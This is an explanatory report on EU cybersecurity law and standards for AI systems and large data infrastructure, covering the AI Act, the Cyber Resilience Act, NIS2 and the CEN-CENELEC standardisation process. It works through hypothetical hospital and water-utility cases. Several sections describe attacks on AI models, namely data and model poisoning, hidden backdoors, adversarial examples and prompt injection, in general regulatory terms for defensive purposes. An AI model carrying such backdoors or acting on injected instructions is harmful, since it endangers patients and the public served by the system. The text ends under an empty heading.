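# EU cybersecurity standards for AI infrastructure and large data systems

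## What is protected, from what, and by whom

The European Union sets cybersecurity requirements for AI infrastructure and large data systems through laws, technical standards, certification schemes and agency guidance. AI infrastructure consists of the data stores, computing clusters, training pipelines, models, interfaces and data centres that an AI system needs. Large data systems store and process data across many machines because there is too much for one. No single EU law covers all of this. The AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, contains the cybersecurity requirements written specifically for AI, while more general laws cover most of the underlying equipment.

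Security specialists describe harm in terms of three properties. Confidentiality means that information does not reach unauthorised people or programs, integrity means that it stays accurate and complete, and availability means that authorised users can access it when they need it. The draft standard prEN 18282, *Artificial intelligence* (CEN-CENELEC, May 2026), takes these definitions from the international standard ISO/IEC 27000. *Cybersecurity of AI and Standardisation* (Bezombes, Brunessaux and Cadzow, 2023) uses AI cybersecurity in a narrow sense, the protection of these properties, and a broad sense that adds features such as data quality, human oversight, accuracy and explainability. The two senses overlap in practice because a person who watches a system for odd behaviour may also be the first to notice an attack.

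### From raw data to the data centre

A hypothetical group of hospitals trains a model to find tumours in X-ray images. Staff collect scans and radiologists' labels and keep them in a shared store. A cluster of machines cleans and combines the records, and engineers train the model on the result. Training produces the model's weights, which are the numbers it learns, and anyone with a copy of them can run the model. Doctors send new scans to the model through an interface. Everything runs on rented cloud machines, in a building that someone must power, cool and guard.

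| Stage | Main assets | If confidentiality fails | If integrity fails | If availability fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Collection | Scans, labels, records of origin | Patients' identities leak | False scans or labels enter the data | The data set has gaps or goes stale |
| Storage | Data store, backups | An intruder copies the whole archive at once | Altered records wait for the next training run | Training and audits stop |
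| Cluster processing | Jobs, temporary files, machine credentials | Temporary copies expose data that the store protects | One tampered job corrupts every record it handles | New data never reaches the model |
| Training | Code, settings, pre-trained components | Outsiders learn the method or see the data | The model acquires hidden behaviour | A costly run has to start again |
| Finished model | Weights, configuration | A thief runs the model without the owner's controls | Changed weights produce wrong diagnoses | Doctors lose the tool |
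| Interface | Queries, answers, access keys | Answers reveal patients' data | Crafted inputs produce wrong answers | Costly queries slow the service for everyone |
| Cloud | Accounts, virtual machines, networks | One customer reads another's data | An intruder with administrator rights changes anything above | Every service on the platform stops |
| Building | Servers, power, cooling, locks | Someone walks out with a disk | Someone tampers with the hardware | Fire or a power cut halts the machines |

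Damage at one stage also carries through to later stages. If someone mislabels scans at collection, every later stage can work as designed and still produce a model that misses tumours. Restoring a server from backup does not fix the model, because the error is in its weights.

In *Multilayer Framework for Good Cybersecurity Practices for AI*, Polemi and Praça (2023) sort the assets to be protected into six groups: data, models, artefacts such as data-governance policies, the people involved, processes, and the tools and environment. The AI Act seems to require a similar breakdown. In *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act*, Nolte, Rateike and Finck (2025) read the Act as obliging providers to assess each component of a system individually before they assess the whole.

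### The five attack classes

Article 15(5) of the AI Act covers high-risk AI systems, which face the Act's strictest requirements short of prohibition. According to the European Commission's *Article 15* page, it requires measures, "where appropriate", to prevent, detect, respond to, resolve and control for data poisoning, model poisoning, adversarial examples, confidentiality attacks and model flaws.

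In data poisoning, an attacker inserts or alters examples in a model's training data to change the model's behaviour. The Act mentions only the training data set. The draft CEN-CENELEC standard extends the definition to data that a system retrieves while it runs, such as documents a chatbot looks up before it answers.

In model poisoning, an attacker changes a model's parameters, architecture or training process, or a pre-trained component on which the developers build. The attacker may aim to degrade the model or to plant a backdoor, which is hidden behaviour that a chosen signal triggers.

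An adversarial example is an input with a small change that causes a model to make a serious mistake. The Act also calls this kind of attack "model evasion". It leaves the training data and the weights unchanged. In *Adversarial Machine Learning*, a taxonomy from the US standards institute NIST, Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025) mention altered stop signs that vision systems classified as speed limit signs.

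Confidentiality attacks extract secrets from an AI system. An attacker who sends queries and studies the answers may work out whether a particular patient's scan was in the training data, reconstruct some of that data, or gather enough information to copy the model.

Model flaws fit poorly in the list because a flaw is a weakness, while the other four items are attacks. Nolte and colleagues call the term vague and find no established counterpart in machine-learning research. They propose reading it as any flaw that lets someone exploit a vulnerability specific to AI. The draft standard defines a model flaw similarly, as a weakness in a model's design, architecture, configuration or implementation "that is exploited" to compromise the system. A note to the definition adds that flaws exist independently of external attacks, which is hard to reconcile with that wording. However, the draft also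 has a clause on preventing model flaws, so a provider could hardly wait until a flaw is exploited to address it.

The list leaves out prompt injection, in which an attacker gives a language model instructions, either directly or hidden in a document the model will read. The draft standard defines both forms and has a separate clause on threats to generative models.

Many attacks on AI do not require an attacker to gain unauthorised access by stealing a password or exploiting a software bug. Vassilev and colleagues note that an attacker can often work through the same interface as paying customers. An attacker can also poison a model by planting material on public web pages that its developers later collect. There may also be nothing to patch because, as Nolte and colleagues point out, these attacks mostly exploit the normal properties of a model that works as intended. The widely used learning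 algorithms also lack security proofs of the kind on which modern cryptography often relies, so developers adopt defences largely because they appear to work.

Nolte and colleagues suggest a test for telling the two kinds of vulnerability apart. A vulnerability is specific to AI if it would disappear when the AI model was replaced with a program that follows rules written by people. A stolen administrator password would still give access to the hospitals' data store, but a scan altered to fool the tumour model would no longer work. Some attacks can exploit either kind of vulnerability. A thief can copy a model's weights by breaking into a server or by querying the interface many times, and the draft standard counts both as model theft.

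Ordinary intrusion has been more common than evasion or poisoning, at least on older evidence. Polemi and Praça cite a 2022 study of 139 industrial machine-learning practitioners, in which most reported attacks concerned general computing infrastructure, with evasion at 2.1% and poisoning at 1.4%. The study predates the mass use of chatbots, and organisations can report only the poisoning they notice, so the figures are probably a poor guide to the risk today.

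### Instruments and the bodies behind them

The European Commission proposes EU laws, which are binding, and the European Parliament and the Council of member states adopt them. A regulation such as the AI Act applies directly, but each country has to write a directive into its own law. Within a law, the articles create the duties and the recitals give the reasons for them. National authorities do most of the enforcing, but the Commission's AI Office supervises general-purpose AI models, such as the large language models behind chatbots.

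Laws of this type set the required results and leave the technical detail to standards. CEN, CENELEC (for electrical technology) and ETSI (for telecommunications) can each adopt a European Standard, or EN. A harmonised standard is an EN that one of them writes at the Commission's request to support a law. Companies don't have to follow it, but once the Commission has cited it in the EU's Official Journal, authorities presume that a product which meets the standard also meets the matching legal requirement. prEN 18282 is a candidate for this status under the AI Act, but it is still a draft and has no such effect yet.

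Other European Standards give no presumption of conformity. One example is EN 304 223, *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems*, which ETSI adopted on 8 December 2025. National standards bodies had until 30 September 2026 to publish or endorse it and to withdraw any conflicting national standard. A company has to follow it only if a contract or some other rule requires it.

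Technical specifications and technical reports rank lower because national bodies do not have to adopt them, but they can still be useful. For example, ETSI supplements its standard with a report of implementation examples and a specification for evaluating systems against it.

Many European Standards draw on texts written by ISO and IEC, the worldwide standards organisations, which CEN and CENELEC can adopt under standing agreements. Two joint CEN and CENELEC committees divide the work, as Bezombes and colleagues describe. JTC 13 handles cybersecurity and data protection, including the ISO 27000 series on managing information security, while JTC 21 handles AI and drafted prEN 18282.

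Certification schemes are a separate route. Under the Cybersecurity Act of 2019, ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, drafts schemes that assessors can use to check a product or service. Under the AI Act, a high-risk system that holds a certificate counts as meeting the Act's cybersecurity requirements to the extent that the certificate covers them. In 2023, however, Polemi and Praça found that there were not yet any methods for working out what an AI scheme should require.

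ENISA publishes non-binding guidance for the whole EU, and national agencies such as Germany's BSI and France's ANSSI publish their own. Stronger instruments can still draw on this guidance. For example, ETSI lists the BSI guide *AI Security Concerns in a Nutshell* and ENISA's 2023 framework among the references for its standard.

### ENISA's three-layer framework

That framework, the *Multilayer Framework for Good Cybersecurity Practices for AI* of June 2023, divides AI security into three layers. The Commission had asked ENISA to collect existing practices and find out how national authorities enforced security requirements for AI. Polemi and Praça, who wrote the report for the agency, recommend treating AI security as an addition to an organisation's ordinary information and communications technology (ICT) security.

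The lowest layer is the ordinary security of everything that hosts an AI system, from buildings and networks to users. An organisation lists its assets, estimates the threats to each and picks countermeasures. The middle layer adds threats specific to AI, such as poisoning, evasion and leaks from models. Because models and their data change, a single assessment before launch is not enough, and Polemi and Praça call for risk management throughout a system's life. The top layer adds the needs of particular sectors, and the worked examples are energy, health, cars and telecommunications. For the hypothetical hospitals, passwords and backups belong to the lowest layer, mislabelled scans to the middle one, and medical devices that run outdated software to the top one.

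The AI Act similarly separates the two lower layers. Recital 76, as reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu, distinguishes attacks on AI-specific assets, such as training data and trained models, from attacks on a system's other digital assets or the ICT infrastructure beneath it. JTC 21 limited prEN 18282 to AI-specific security. Conventional security requirements for the supporting infrastructure "remain applicable" but are outside the standard's scope, so a provider could meet it in full and still run its model on a badly protected server. ETSI's standard separates the layers less strictly and includes securing the infrastructure among its thirteen principles.

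In the framework, Polemi and Praça wrote that "No new standards or legislative instruments are needed", only targeted guidelines, practices and tools. That judgement has held up poorly. Three months earlier, in another ENISA report, Bezombes and colleagues had agreed that general standards could cover much of AI security, since AI is in essence software, but they also found gaps, including the traceability of data and AI components and ways to measure robustness. The standards bodies evidently saw a need too, and have since produced EN 304 223 and prEN 18282. The framework's survey of national authorities is less disputable. It found that their readiness to monitor and enforce AI security was low.

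The framework was the last step in a series that began with ENISA's survey of threats to AI and continued with its study of controls for machine-learning systems, according to the European Commission's *ENISA publications on AI and cybersecurity*. The page for ENISA's *Cybersecurity of AI and Standardisation* lists the agency's reports on two specific uses of AI, medical imaging and forecasting electricity demand.

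ENISA's more recent work is mostly about attackers who use AI. ENISA (2026) warns in its July note, *ENISA's View on Cybersecurity in the Frontier AI Era*, that attackers can weaponise a newly disclosed vulnerability within 15 minutes. One organisation told the agency that it had registered about 80 vulnerabilities in the first quarter of 2025 and close to 500 in the first quarter of 2026, and then about 500 a day once it used tools built on the most advanced models. ENISA gives less space to the security of AI systems themselves, but it lists model poisoning among the threats that service providers must prepare for, and describes attackers who get in through a trusted software update or a compromised open-source component.

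In November 2026 ENISA rated the threat level in the EU over 2025 and 2026 as "substantial" (Kitson, 2026). Under the European Commission's action plan for cybersecurity and AI, ENISA is to issue guidance, best practices and advisories on protection against attacks that use AI, starting in the third quarter of 2026 (European Commission, 2026).

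## Which EU laws apply to which part of the infrastructure

A hypothetical software company sells an AI system to a water utility. The system reads pressure sensors in the mains and adjusts pumps and valves to prevent burst pipes and pressure so low that dirty water seeps in. The company started from an open-weight model, whose weights anyone can download, and trained it further in a commercial cloud on the utility's sensor data. The utility runs the finished software on its own servers.

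Four EU laws are relevant here, and they apply on different grounds. The AI Act applies based on the use of an AI system, the Cyber Resilience Act on the sale of a digital product, the NIS2 directive on an organisation's sector and size, and the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) on the presence of personal data. One party can therefore have duties under several laws for the same software, while other parts of the infrastructure carry fewer duties than one might expect.

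### The pressure software under the AI Act

The AI Act places most duties on the provider, which develops a system and sells it under its own name. In the example, the provider is the software company. The utility is the deployer, which uses the system under its own authority.

Annex III of the Act lists high-risk uses, including safety components in the supply of water, gas, heating and electricity, because a failure could endanger life and health on a large scale (*Recital 55*). The law firm McCann FitzGerald, in *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight*, calls the category "a narrow gateway" because a system has to meet several conditions at once. The European Commission's *Critical Infrastructure* page gives draft examples. An AI pressure sensor in a water monitoring system is a safety component, but a tool that predicts when a gas pipeline needs maintenance is not, since separate safety systems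 keep working without it. A tool that only monitors a power grid's network for intruders is not one either. AI that controls fire alarms in a cloud computing centre is a safety component, so the data centre in the example could contain a high-risk system.

The pressure software is harder to classify than a sensor because it also runs the pumps. Recital 55 describes safety components as systems that protect infrastructure or people but are not necessary for the infrastructure to function, and a utility may be unable to operate without pressure control. The July 2026 amendments in *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) seem to settle the matter. A component qualifies if its purpose is to prevent or mitigate risks to health and safety, or if its failure would endanger people or property. A new paragraph in Article 6 excludes systems with a purely non-safety role, such as optimising performance,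 but the next paragraph reverses this for any system whose failure would endanger health and safety. The company therefore could not avoid the high-risk rules by marketing its software as an energy saver.

Under Article 15(5) of the AI Act, a high-risk AI system must withstand unauthorised third parties who exploit its vulnerabilities to change how it is used, what it produces or how well it works. The technical solutions must suit the circumstances and the risks. Where appropriate, they must include measures against five listed threats, including data poisoning and model flaws. A company whose AI system controls valves, for example, must check that nobody has tampered with the sensor readings used in training, that the downloaded model has no backdoor, and that maliciously crafted readings can't make the finished system open the wrong valve.

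Protection must be "appropriate", so the company decides how much is enough and has to justify its decision in the technical documentation. The requirement may not cover insiders, since an engineer with permission to edit the training data is arguably not an unauthorised third party. However, the list of attacks in the same paragraph of the law is not limited to third parties, so the company would be unwise to ignore the risk from its own staff.

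Article 15(4) requires robustness against errors, faults and inconsistencies, which includes accidents such as a sensor drifting out of calibration. Deliberate falsification of the sensor's readings is a cybersecurity problem under Article 15(5). The Cyber Resilience Act offers a way to satisfy the cybersecurity requirements, but not the robustness requirements.

Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's marked-up copy of the Act, shows no change to the wording of Article 15. The marked-up Act also requires the provider to run a quality management system, carry out a conformity assessment and keep its documentation for ten years. The provider's instructions to the utility must state the level of cybersecurity against which it tested the system, and any foreseeable circumstances that could lower that level.

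As a deployer, the utility has lighter duties under Article 26. It must follow the instructions, put competent people in charge of oversight, monitor the system and keep its logs for at least six months. Because it owns the sensors, it must also ensure that the readings it feeds in are relevant and sufficiently representative.

These roles can change. If the utility bought a maintenance-prediction tool and used it to control pressure, the utility would become the provider of a high-risk system. Under the amended Article 25, the original seller would then have to hand over technical documentation, disclose known limitations and failure modes, and give access for testing. A seller can avoid these obligations by clearly specifying in advance that its system must not be turned into a high-risk one.

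### When the high-risk rules start

The rules for Annex III systems were due to apply from 2 August 2026. The European Parliament approved a postponement in June 2026, largely because the supporting standards were late. The vote was 423 to 57, with 174 abstentions, according to Parliament's *AI Act* (2026) press release. The rules will now apply from 2 December 2027 to Annex III systems, including the pressure software, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products covered by the EU safety laws listed in Annex I. The hospitals' tumour detector would normally fall into the second group as a medical device.

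Machinery is now treated separately, so Article 15 would not apply directly to a pump with similar built-in controls if it were sold as machinery. Instead, the Commission must add corresponding requirements to the Machinery Regulation, and these must apply by 2 August 2028. By 2 August 2027, the Commission must also specify where other product laws give equivalent protection, so that it can limit the AI Act's own requirements, including Article 15. It can do this for AI in regulated products, but not for a system that is high-risk only because of Annex III.

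A grace period weakens the new dates, because the high-risk rules apply to a system already on the market only if its design changes significantly after the relevant date. Under recital 39 of the amending regulation, what counts is when the first unit of a "type and model" went on the market. If the company sold one copy of its software in November 2027, it could go on selling identical copies without meeting Article 15(5). This rewards leaving a design unchanged, which is often bad for security. It is also unclear whether retraining the model on new sensor data would count as a significant change. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case, but that deadline would apply in the example only if the utility counts as a public authority.

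### The open-weight model

If the downloaded model is general-purpose, meaning that it can perform many different tasks, its developer has duties under a separate chapter of the AI Act. Only developers of the most capable models, those "with systemic risk", also have a cybersecurity duty, under Article 55. The Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 computing operations, and the Commission can also designate models as posing such risk.

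The developer of such a model must evaluate it, including through adversarial testing, assess and mitigate systemic risks, and report serious incidents to the AI Office. It must also ensure adequate cybersecurity for both the model and its physical infrastructure. This cybersecurity duty is the clearest case in which the AI Act itself covers a data centre. In the example, it would cover the machines the developer used to train the original model, but not the commercial cloud that the software company rented later. Publishing the weights removes most of the reason to guard them against theft. Protection before release still matters, because an intruder could plant a backdoor that every later user would download.

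The 2026 amendments did not change Article 55. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline that its research service updated in October 2026, the chapter containing the article has applied since 2 August 2025. Developers of models already on the market on that date have until 2 August 2027 to comply.

If a model is below the systemic-risk threshold, its developer has no cybersecurity duty under this chapter. The software company is then largely responsible for a backdoor in the model, because Article 15(5) covers tampering with "pre-trained components used in training". The company would have to find a flaw in a model it did not make and may not be able to inspect fully.

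Article 25(4) of the AI Act requires the provider of a high-risk system and its suppliers to agree in writing on the information, technical access and other assistance the provider needs. The European Union added AI models to the supplies listed there and made breaches subject to fines. Suppliers of free and open-source components are exempt, but the exemption does not cover general-purpose models, so the developer of an open-weight general-purpose model must reach such an agreement. It is hard to see how this would happen when a company downloads the model from a public website, since the company may have no contact with the developer beyond accepting a licence.

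National authorities would supervise the pressure software. The AI Office has exclusive authority over many AI systems built on a general-purpose model from the same provider, but the amended Act leaves those used in critical infrastructure to national authorities.

### The Cyber Resilience Act

The same software is also a product, so the company owes a second set of duties as its manufacturer. The Cyber Resilience Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/2847, applies to hardware and software on the EU market whose intended or foreseeable use includes a direct or indirect data connection, according to cyberresilienceact.eu's *Frequently asked questions*. The law firm Lewis Silkin quotes Commission guidance confirming that standalone software can be covered. The pressure software exchanges data with sensors and pumps, so it is clearly covered.

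The result would probably be different if the company hosted the system itself and the utility only logged in through a web browser. The Act covers remote data processing that is part of a product and that the product needs to perform one of its functions. It generally does not cover an online service with no accompanying product. It also does not cover the cloud where the company trained the model, because the finished software works without it. However, the company must still consider risks that arise during development, including tampering with the training data.

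The Cyber Resilience Act excludes some products because other laws already cover their security, including medical devices, cars and certified aviation equipment. If the hospitals' tumour detector is a medical device, it is therefore subject to the AI Act and the Medical Devices Regulation but not to the Cyber Resilience Act. The law firm Taylor Wessing (2025) gives the Medical Devices Regulation as an example of a sectoral law with its own cybersecurity requirements.

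The Cyber Resilience Act's duty to report vulnerabilities and incidents has applied since 11 September 2026, and its main duties apply from 11 December 2027, according to the European Commission's *Commission publishes new guidance to support timely Cyber Resilience Act implementation*.

### How one product's compliance counts under both laws

In slides for an ENISA webinar, the AI Office (2025) described the Cyber Resilience Act as the general set of cybersecurity rules for digital products and the AI Act as the AI-specific one, with a single conformity assessment for products under both. Article 12 of the Cyber Resilience Act makes the connection. Springlex's *Article 12 High-risk AI systems* and Prighter's *Article 12 High-risk AI systems* reproduce the text. For the pressure software, the process would run as follows:

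1. The company establishes that its software is a product under the Cyber Resilience Act and a high-risk system under Article 6 of the AI Act.
2. It assesses the product's cybersecurity risks and uses the result in design, development and maintenance.
3. It meets the essential requirements in Annex I of the Cyber Resilience Act. Part I concerns the product, for example its protection against unauthorised access, and Part II concerns the manufacturer's process for finding and fixing vulnerabilities.
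4. It demonstrates in the EU declaration of conformity, the signed document in which a manufacturer takes responsibility for compliance, that the product reaches the level of cybersecurity protection required by Article 15 of the AI Act.
5. It carries out the conformity assessment, normally under the AI Act's procedure.

Authorities must then treat the software as meeting the cybersecurity requirements of Article 15 of the AI Act. The company still has to show separately that the software is accurate and robust, and that it meets the Act's other requirements, such as human oversight.

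For a safety component in water supply, the AI Act's procedure is internal control, in which the company checks its own work without an outside assessor. For certain products that the Cyber Resilience Act classes as important or critical, such as firewalls, that act's own procedures replace internal control for the cybersecurity requirements, according to the text in Cyberday's *Article 12.1*. A firewall maker therefore can't avoid a stricter check by adding a high-risk AI function. The classification depends on a product's core function, so a login screen would not turn the pressure software into an identity-management product.

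The 2026 amendments repeated the rule in the AI Act itself, as a new Article 42(3), which gives the company no new exemption. According to recital 19, the purpose is to make the connection between the two laws more visible, and their interplay "should not be affected".

### Whether the route misses attacks on AI

An attacker could alter readings in the cloud store so that the model learns to treat dangerous pressure as normal. The finished software could contain this flaw even if it had encrypted connections, strong access controls and no known bugs. The essential requirements of the Cyber Resilience Act apply to digital products in general and do not mention training data or adversarial examples. If meeting those requirements alone were enough to satisfy Article 15 of the AI Act, the Article 12 route would leave much of Article 15(5) without effect.

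Meeting the general requirements counts toward a product's compliance with the AI Act only if the declaration also demonstrates the level of protection required by Article 15, which covers poisoning and evasion. According to recital 77 of the AI Act, in the copy published by DATUREX, the risk assessment should consider "AI specific vulnerabilities such as data poisoning or adversarial attacks". The Cyber Resilience Act has a matching recital. Courts use recitals to interpret the articles, so these two make it difficult to defend a risk assessment that ignores the training data.

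Recital 19 of the amending regulation also supports this reading, because it limits the effect to requirements covered by the declaration of conformity or part of it. A declaration that covered only passwords and software updates would therefore not protect the company from a finding that it had neglected poisoning.

This closes the legal gap, but the rules for proving compliance are weaker. Neither Act specifies what a declaration must contain to demonstrate the level of cybersecurity Article 15 requires, and under internal control no outside body has to examine the company's reasoning before the software goes on sale. A national authority can demand the documentation later, possibly after an incident. A harmonised standard for AI cybersecurity would give companies and authorities a common benchmark, but prEN 18282 is still a draft.

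By early December 2026, the European Commission had apparently still not published dedicated guidance on how the AI Act and the Cyber Resilience Act interact. Bertuzzi (2025), in *EU Commission to clarify AI Act interplay with cyber rules*, reported in October 2025 that the Commission would issue this guidance and had set up a group to work on it. The Commission's draft guidance on the Cyber Resilience Act left the subject for possible later documents, according to the Product Compliance Institute's *Draft Commission guidance on the Cyber Resilience Act* (2026). When the Commission published its non-binding guidance on that act in July 2026, with 67 practical examples, the topics it highlighted included open-source software, support periods and risk assessment, but not AI.

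According to the law firm Hannes Snellman, Article 12 starts to apply on 11 December 2027, nine days after the AI Act's rules for Annex III systems start on 2 December. A company that first sold its pressure software between those dates would seem to have to show compliance with Article 15 directly. The gap is likely to matter only to companies planning a launch in that period.

### The utility and the cloud provider under NIS2

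The AI Act and the Cyber Resilience Act regulate what the company sells. NIS2, Directive (EU) 2022/2555, requires the utility to secure its other computers and sets general security rules for the cloud, which the other two laws do not do. It applies to organisations in 18 sectors, including energy, transport, health, drinking water and digital infrastructure.

The NIS2 Directive lists drinking-water suppliers, cloud providers and data-centre operators under its highly critical sectors. It generally covers medium-sized and large organisations, which broadly means those with at least 50 staff or with more than €10 million in both annual turnover and total assets. Smaller organisations can also be covered, for example if disrupting their service could significantly affect public health. Member states had to apply their national versions from 18 October 2024, but many were late.

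Under Article 21, the utility must manage risks to all the networks and information systems it uses for its services. The required measures include access control, incident handling, backups and supply-chain security. When it chooses suppliers, it must consider their specific vulnerabilities and how securely they develop their products. This gives the utility a legal reason to ask the software company where the training data came from and who could change it, even before the AI Act's high-risk rules apply.

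The supply-chain duty in NIS2 covers the access of every contractor, including, for example, the one who maintains a utility's pumps. Verifying an AI model's origin does not secure that access. Standard Intelligence, a compliance vendor, therefore overstates what AI-specific controls like this one achieve when it argues that they typically satisfy the duty because they are stricter.

NIS2 applies to the cloud provider in its own right, and an implementing regulation sets more detailed rules for cloud services. The provider must secure its services, but it does not have to check whether a customer's data would produce a safe model. If someone sent false readings through the utility's normal data feed, the provider could meet all its NIS2 duties and still host the poisoned data. The AI Act adds little here, although Article 25(4) might require a written agreement with the provider if renting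 out machines for training counts as supplying a service used in the high-risk system.

Selling software to the utility does not by itself bring the software company under NIS2. If the company is medium-sized and also manages the system remotely for the utility, it might count as a managed service provider, which is one of the activities NIS2 lists. Otherwise, its offices and development machines could fall outside NIS2, even though an attacker might reach the utility through them.

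The Commission proposed targeted changes to NIS2 and a revised Cybersecurity Act in January 2026, according to Digital Watch's *EU Commission’s new guidance to push Cybersecurity Resilience Act*. The existing duties apply until the Parliament and the Council adopt these proposals.

### Personal data and the financial sector

Readings from household water meters are usually personal data because they can reveal when people are at home, while pressure readings from a water main are not. If the company trained its model on household readings, Article 32 of the GDPR would require whoever decides how to use the data, and anyone who processes it on their behalf, such as the cloud provider, to provide security appropriate to the risk. The Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which has applied since 17 January 2025, sets technology-risk rules for banks, insurers and other financial firms. It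 does not cover the utility, but the same cloud provider may have to meet contract terms under DORA for its banking customers, and European financial supervisors can oversee the provider directly if they designate it as critical.

### Who answers for a poisoned model

The duties overlap most visibly after an attack. If an intruder used a stolen company password to alter the training data, the company would have to answer under Article 15(5) for failing to prevent or detect the change. It would also have to correct the system, and could face questions under the Cyber Resilience Act about its risk assessment. The utility might have to explain under NIS2 how it had vetted its supplier. The cloud provider would face scrutiny mainly if weak protection of its own service had contributed to the attack. Several authorities could therefore examine the same attack under different laws, and the incident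 might have to be reported more than once.

The table sets out the duties for the example, with two variants at the end.

| Part | Law | Responsible party | Date of application |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pressure software as a high-risk AI system, including its training data | AI Act, Article 15(5) | Software company, as provider | 2 December 2027 |
| The same software as a digital product | Cyber Resilience Act | Software company, as manufacturer | 11 December 2027; reporting since 11 September 2026 |
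| Day-to-day use and oversight of the software | AI Act, Article 26 | Utility, as deployer | 2 December 2027 |
| Utility's networks, servers and suppliers | NIS2, Article 21, through national law | Utility, if within the scope of NIS2 | 18 October 2024 |
| Open-weight general-purpose model with systemic risk, and the machines behind it | AI Act, Article 55 | Model's developer | 2 August 2025; 2 August 2027 for models on the market before then |
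| Open-weight model without systemic risk, once part of the pressure software | AI Act, Article 15(5) | Software company | 2 December 2027 |
| Cloud platform and data-centre building | NIS2, Article 21, through national law | Cloud provider and data-centre operator | 18 October 2024 |
| Household meter data, if used | GDPR, Article 32 | Whoever controls the data and whoever processes it for them | 25 May 2018 |
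| Variant: high-risk AI in a regulated product such as a medical device | AI Act, Article 15(5) | Provider of the product | 2 August 2028 |
| Variant: high-risk AI in machinery | Machinery Regulation, once the Commission has added AI requirements | Machinery manufacturer | By 2 August 2028 |

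## How a legal requirement becomes a European standard

Harmonised standards are supposed to define "appropriate" protection for a product such as the pressure software, but by late October 2026 only one standard for the AI Act had completed the whole procedure. That standard, EN 18286, covers quality management systems, the internal procedures a provider uses to make sure its AI systems comply with the Act. The cybersecurity standard, prEN 18282, has to go through the same steps.

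### From the Commission's request to a draft

Regulation (EU) No 1025/2012 sets out the procedure. The Commission starts the process with a standardisation request, a formal decision that specifies the standards it wants, the legal requirements they must cover and a deadline. Before adopting the request, the Commission consults the standards bodies and the groups that represent consumers, workers, small businesses and the environment, and national governments then vote on the text in a committee. The Commission sent the AI request to CEN and CENELEC, not to ETSI. In its current form, the request covers the AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems, including cybersecurity, as well as quality management and conformity assessment.

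CEN and CENELEC are private organisations and may refuse a request, but they accepted this one. Their members are national standards bodies such as Germany's DIN, 34 in all according to Euronews (2025). In February 2026 the European Commission told the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions, that the standards bodies are mainly responsible for the work from when they accept a request until they deliver the standards.

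Working groups of JTC 21, the joint committee on AI, write the drafts. National standards bodies appoint the experts, and each participating country has a "mirror committee" that decides its position. According to CADE's *European experts convene in Stavanger to harmonise AI standards*, more than 300 experts from 24 countries were involved in the committee's work in May 2025, alongside over 1,000 specialists in the mirror committees. The groups work by consensus, which in standards work means that no important party maintains a serious objection, even if some disagree. The four consumer, union, small-business and environmental organisations can join the discussions but have no vote.

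The Commission has no vote either. It told the Ombudsman that seven of its officials were registered as observers in JTC 21, five of them from the AI Office unit that supervises the Act. These observers explain the law to the experts and comment on drafts but don't write them. In February 2025, about a dozen officials reviewed every draft and found problems with the standards' level of technical detail, structure, scope and how they fitted together.

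CEN and CENELEC might have adopted ISO/IEC 42001, an existing international standard on AI management systems. The European Commission judged it unsuitable for the AI Act's quality-management requirement, partly because it uses a different definition of risk. ISO generally defines risk as the effect of uncertainty on objectives, which may be a company's own commercial objectives. The AI Act defines it as the probability of harm combined with its severity. Under ISO's definition, a water company could manage every threat to its profits and still neglect a threat to its customers' health. JTC 21 therefore developed a separate standard, EN 18286.

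### From the public enquiry to the Official Journal

When a draft is ready, the national standards bodies hold a public enquiry, in which they vote on the draft and collect comments from any interested person or organisation. For EN 18286, the enquiry ran from 30 October 2025 to 22 January 2026, according to the compliance vendor Lumenova AI (2025). The experts normally revise the text in response, and the national bodies then hold a formal vote on the final version. They can accept or reject it but can no longer change its technical content. A catalogue entry shows that the formal vote on EN 18286 closed on 11 June 2026. The standard was out by the end of July, when CEN and CENELEC announced it in *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026).

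Publication alone gives a standard no legal effect under the AI Act. The Commission must first assess whether the standard meets the request and the law. It can hire outside consultants for this, but for AI it chose to use AI Office staff, supported by its research service. The assessors use a checklist that the Commission agreed with CEN and CENELEC. A standard should be coherent with EU law without reinterpreting it, leave no room for arbitrary choices and contain reproducible tests. Its requirements should also concern a product's design and properties, not the competence or resources of the company behind it. This last criterion fits AI systems less well than physical products such as pumps, because a quality management system is by nature about the company, and much of the protection against poisoning consists of how people collect and check data.

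If the assessment is positive, the Commission cites the standard in the Official Journal. It did this for EN 18286 on 14 October 2026, through Implementing Decision (EU) 2026/2274, according to Digital Policy Alert, a database of digital regulation. The European Parliament's timeline gives October as the month the standard was published, but this seems to be the month it was cited. The presumption of conformity starts on the day the reference appears in the Journal, as the Commission explained in a similar decision on digital product passports. Providers can therefore already rely on EN 18286, more than a year before the quality-management duty applies to Annex III systems.

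The presumption applies only to the requirements a standard covers. CEN-CENELEC's *First Standard Approved under the AI Act*, a notice about the work of the consumer organisation ANEC, mentions that EN 18286 also addresses cybersecurity measures, but EN 18286 is a standard for the provider's management system. If the software company followed it in full, authorities would presume that its quality management was adequate, but the company would still have to prove that the pressure software itself could withstand an attack.

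A member state or the European Parliament can lodge a formal objection to a cited standard if it considers that the standard falls short of the law. The Commission then decides whether to keep the citation, restrict it or withdraw it.

### If no adequate standard arrives

Article 41 of the AI Act allows the Commission to write the technical rules itself, as "common specifications", if two conditions hold. First, the standards bodies must have refused the request, missed its deadline, or delivered standards that do not comply with it or do not sufficiently address fundamental rights. Second, the Official Journal must not cite a standard covering the requirement or be expected to cite one within a reasonable time. Common specifications give the same presumption of conformity as a cited standard. A provider that does not follow them must justify that its own solution is at least equivalent,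 which puts more pressure on companies than a voluntary standard does.

For cybersecurity, the missed deadlines already seem to satisfy the first condition. The second is harder to establish while prEN 18282 is making progress. In February 2026 the European Commission had no plans for common specifications, but it was considering guidance to fill the gap and said it would reconsider if the finished standards proved inadequate. Its reluctance is understandable. JTC 21 has hundreds of experts, and the Commission needed a dozen officials just to review the drafts, so writing its own specifications might well have been no faster.

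### Two missed deadlines and a faster procedure

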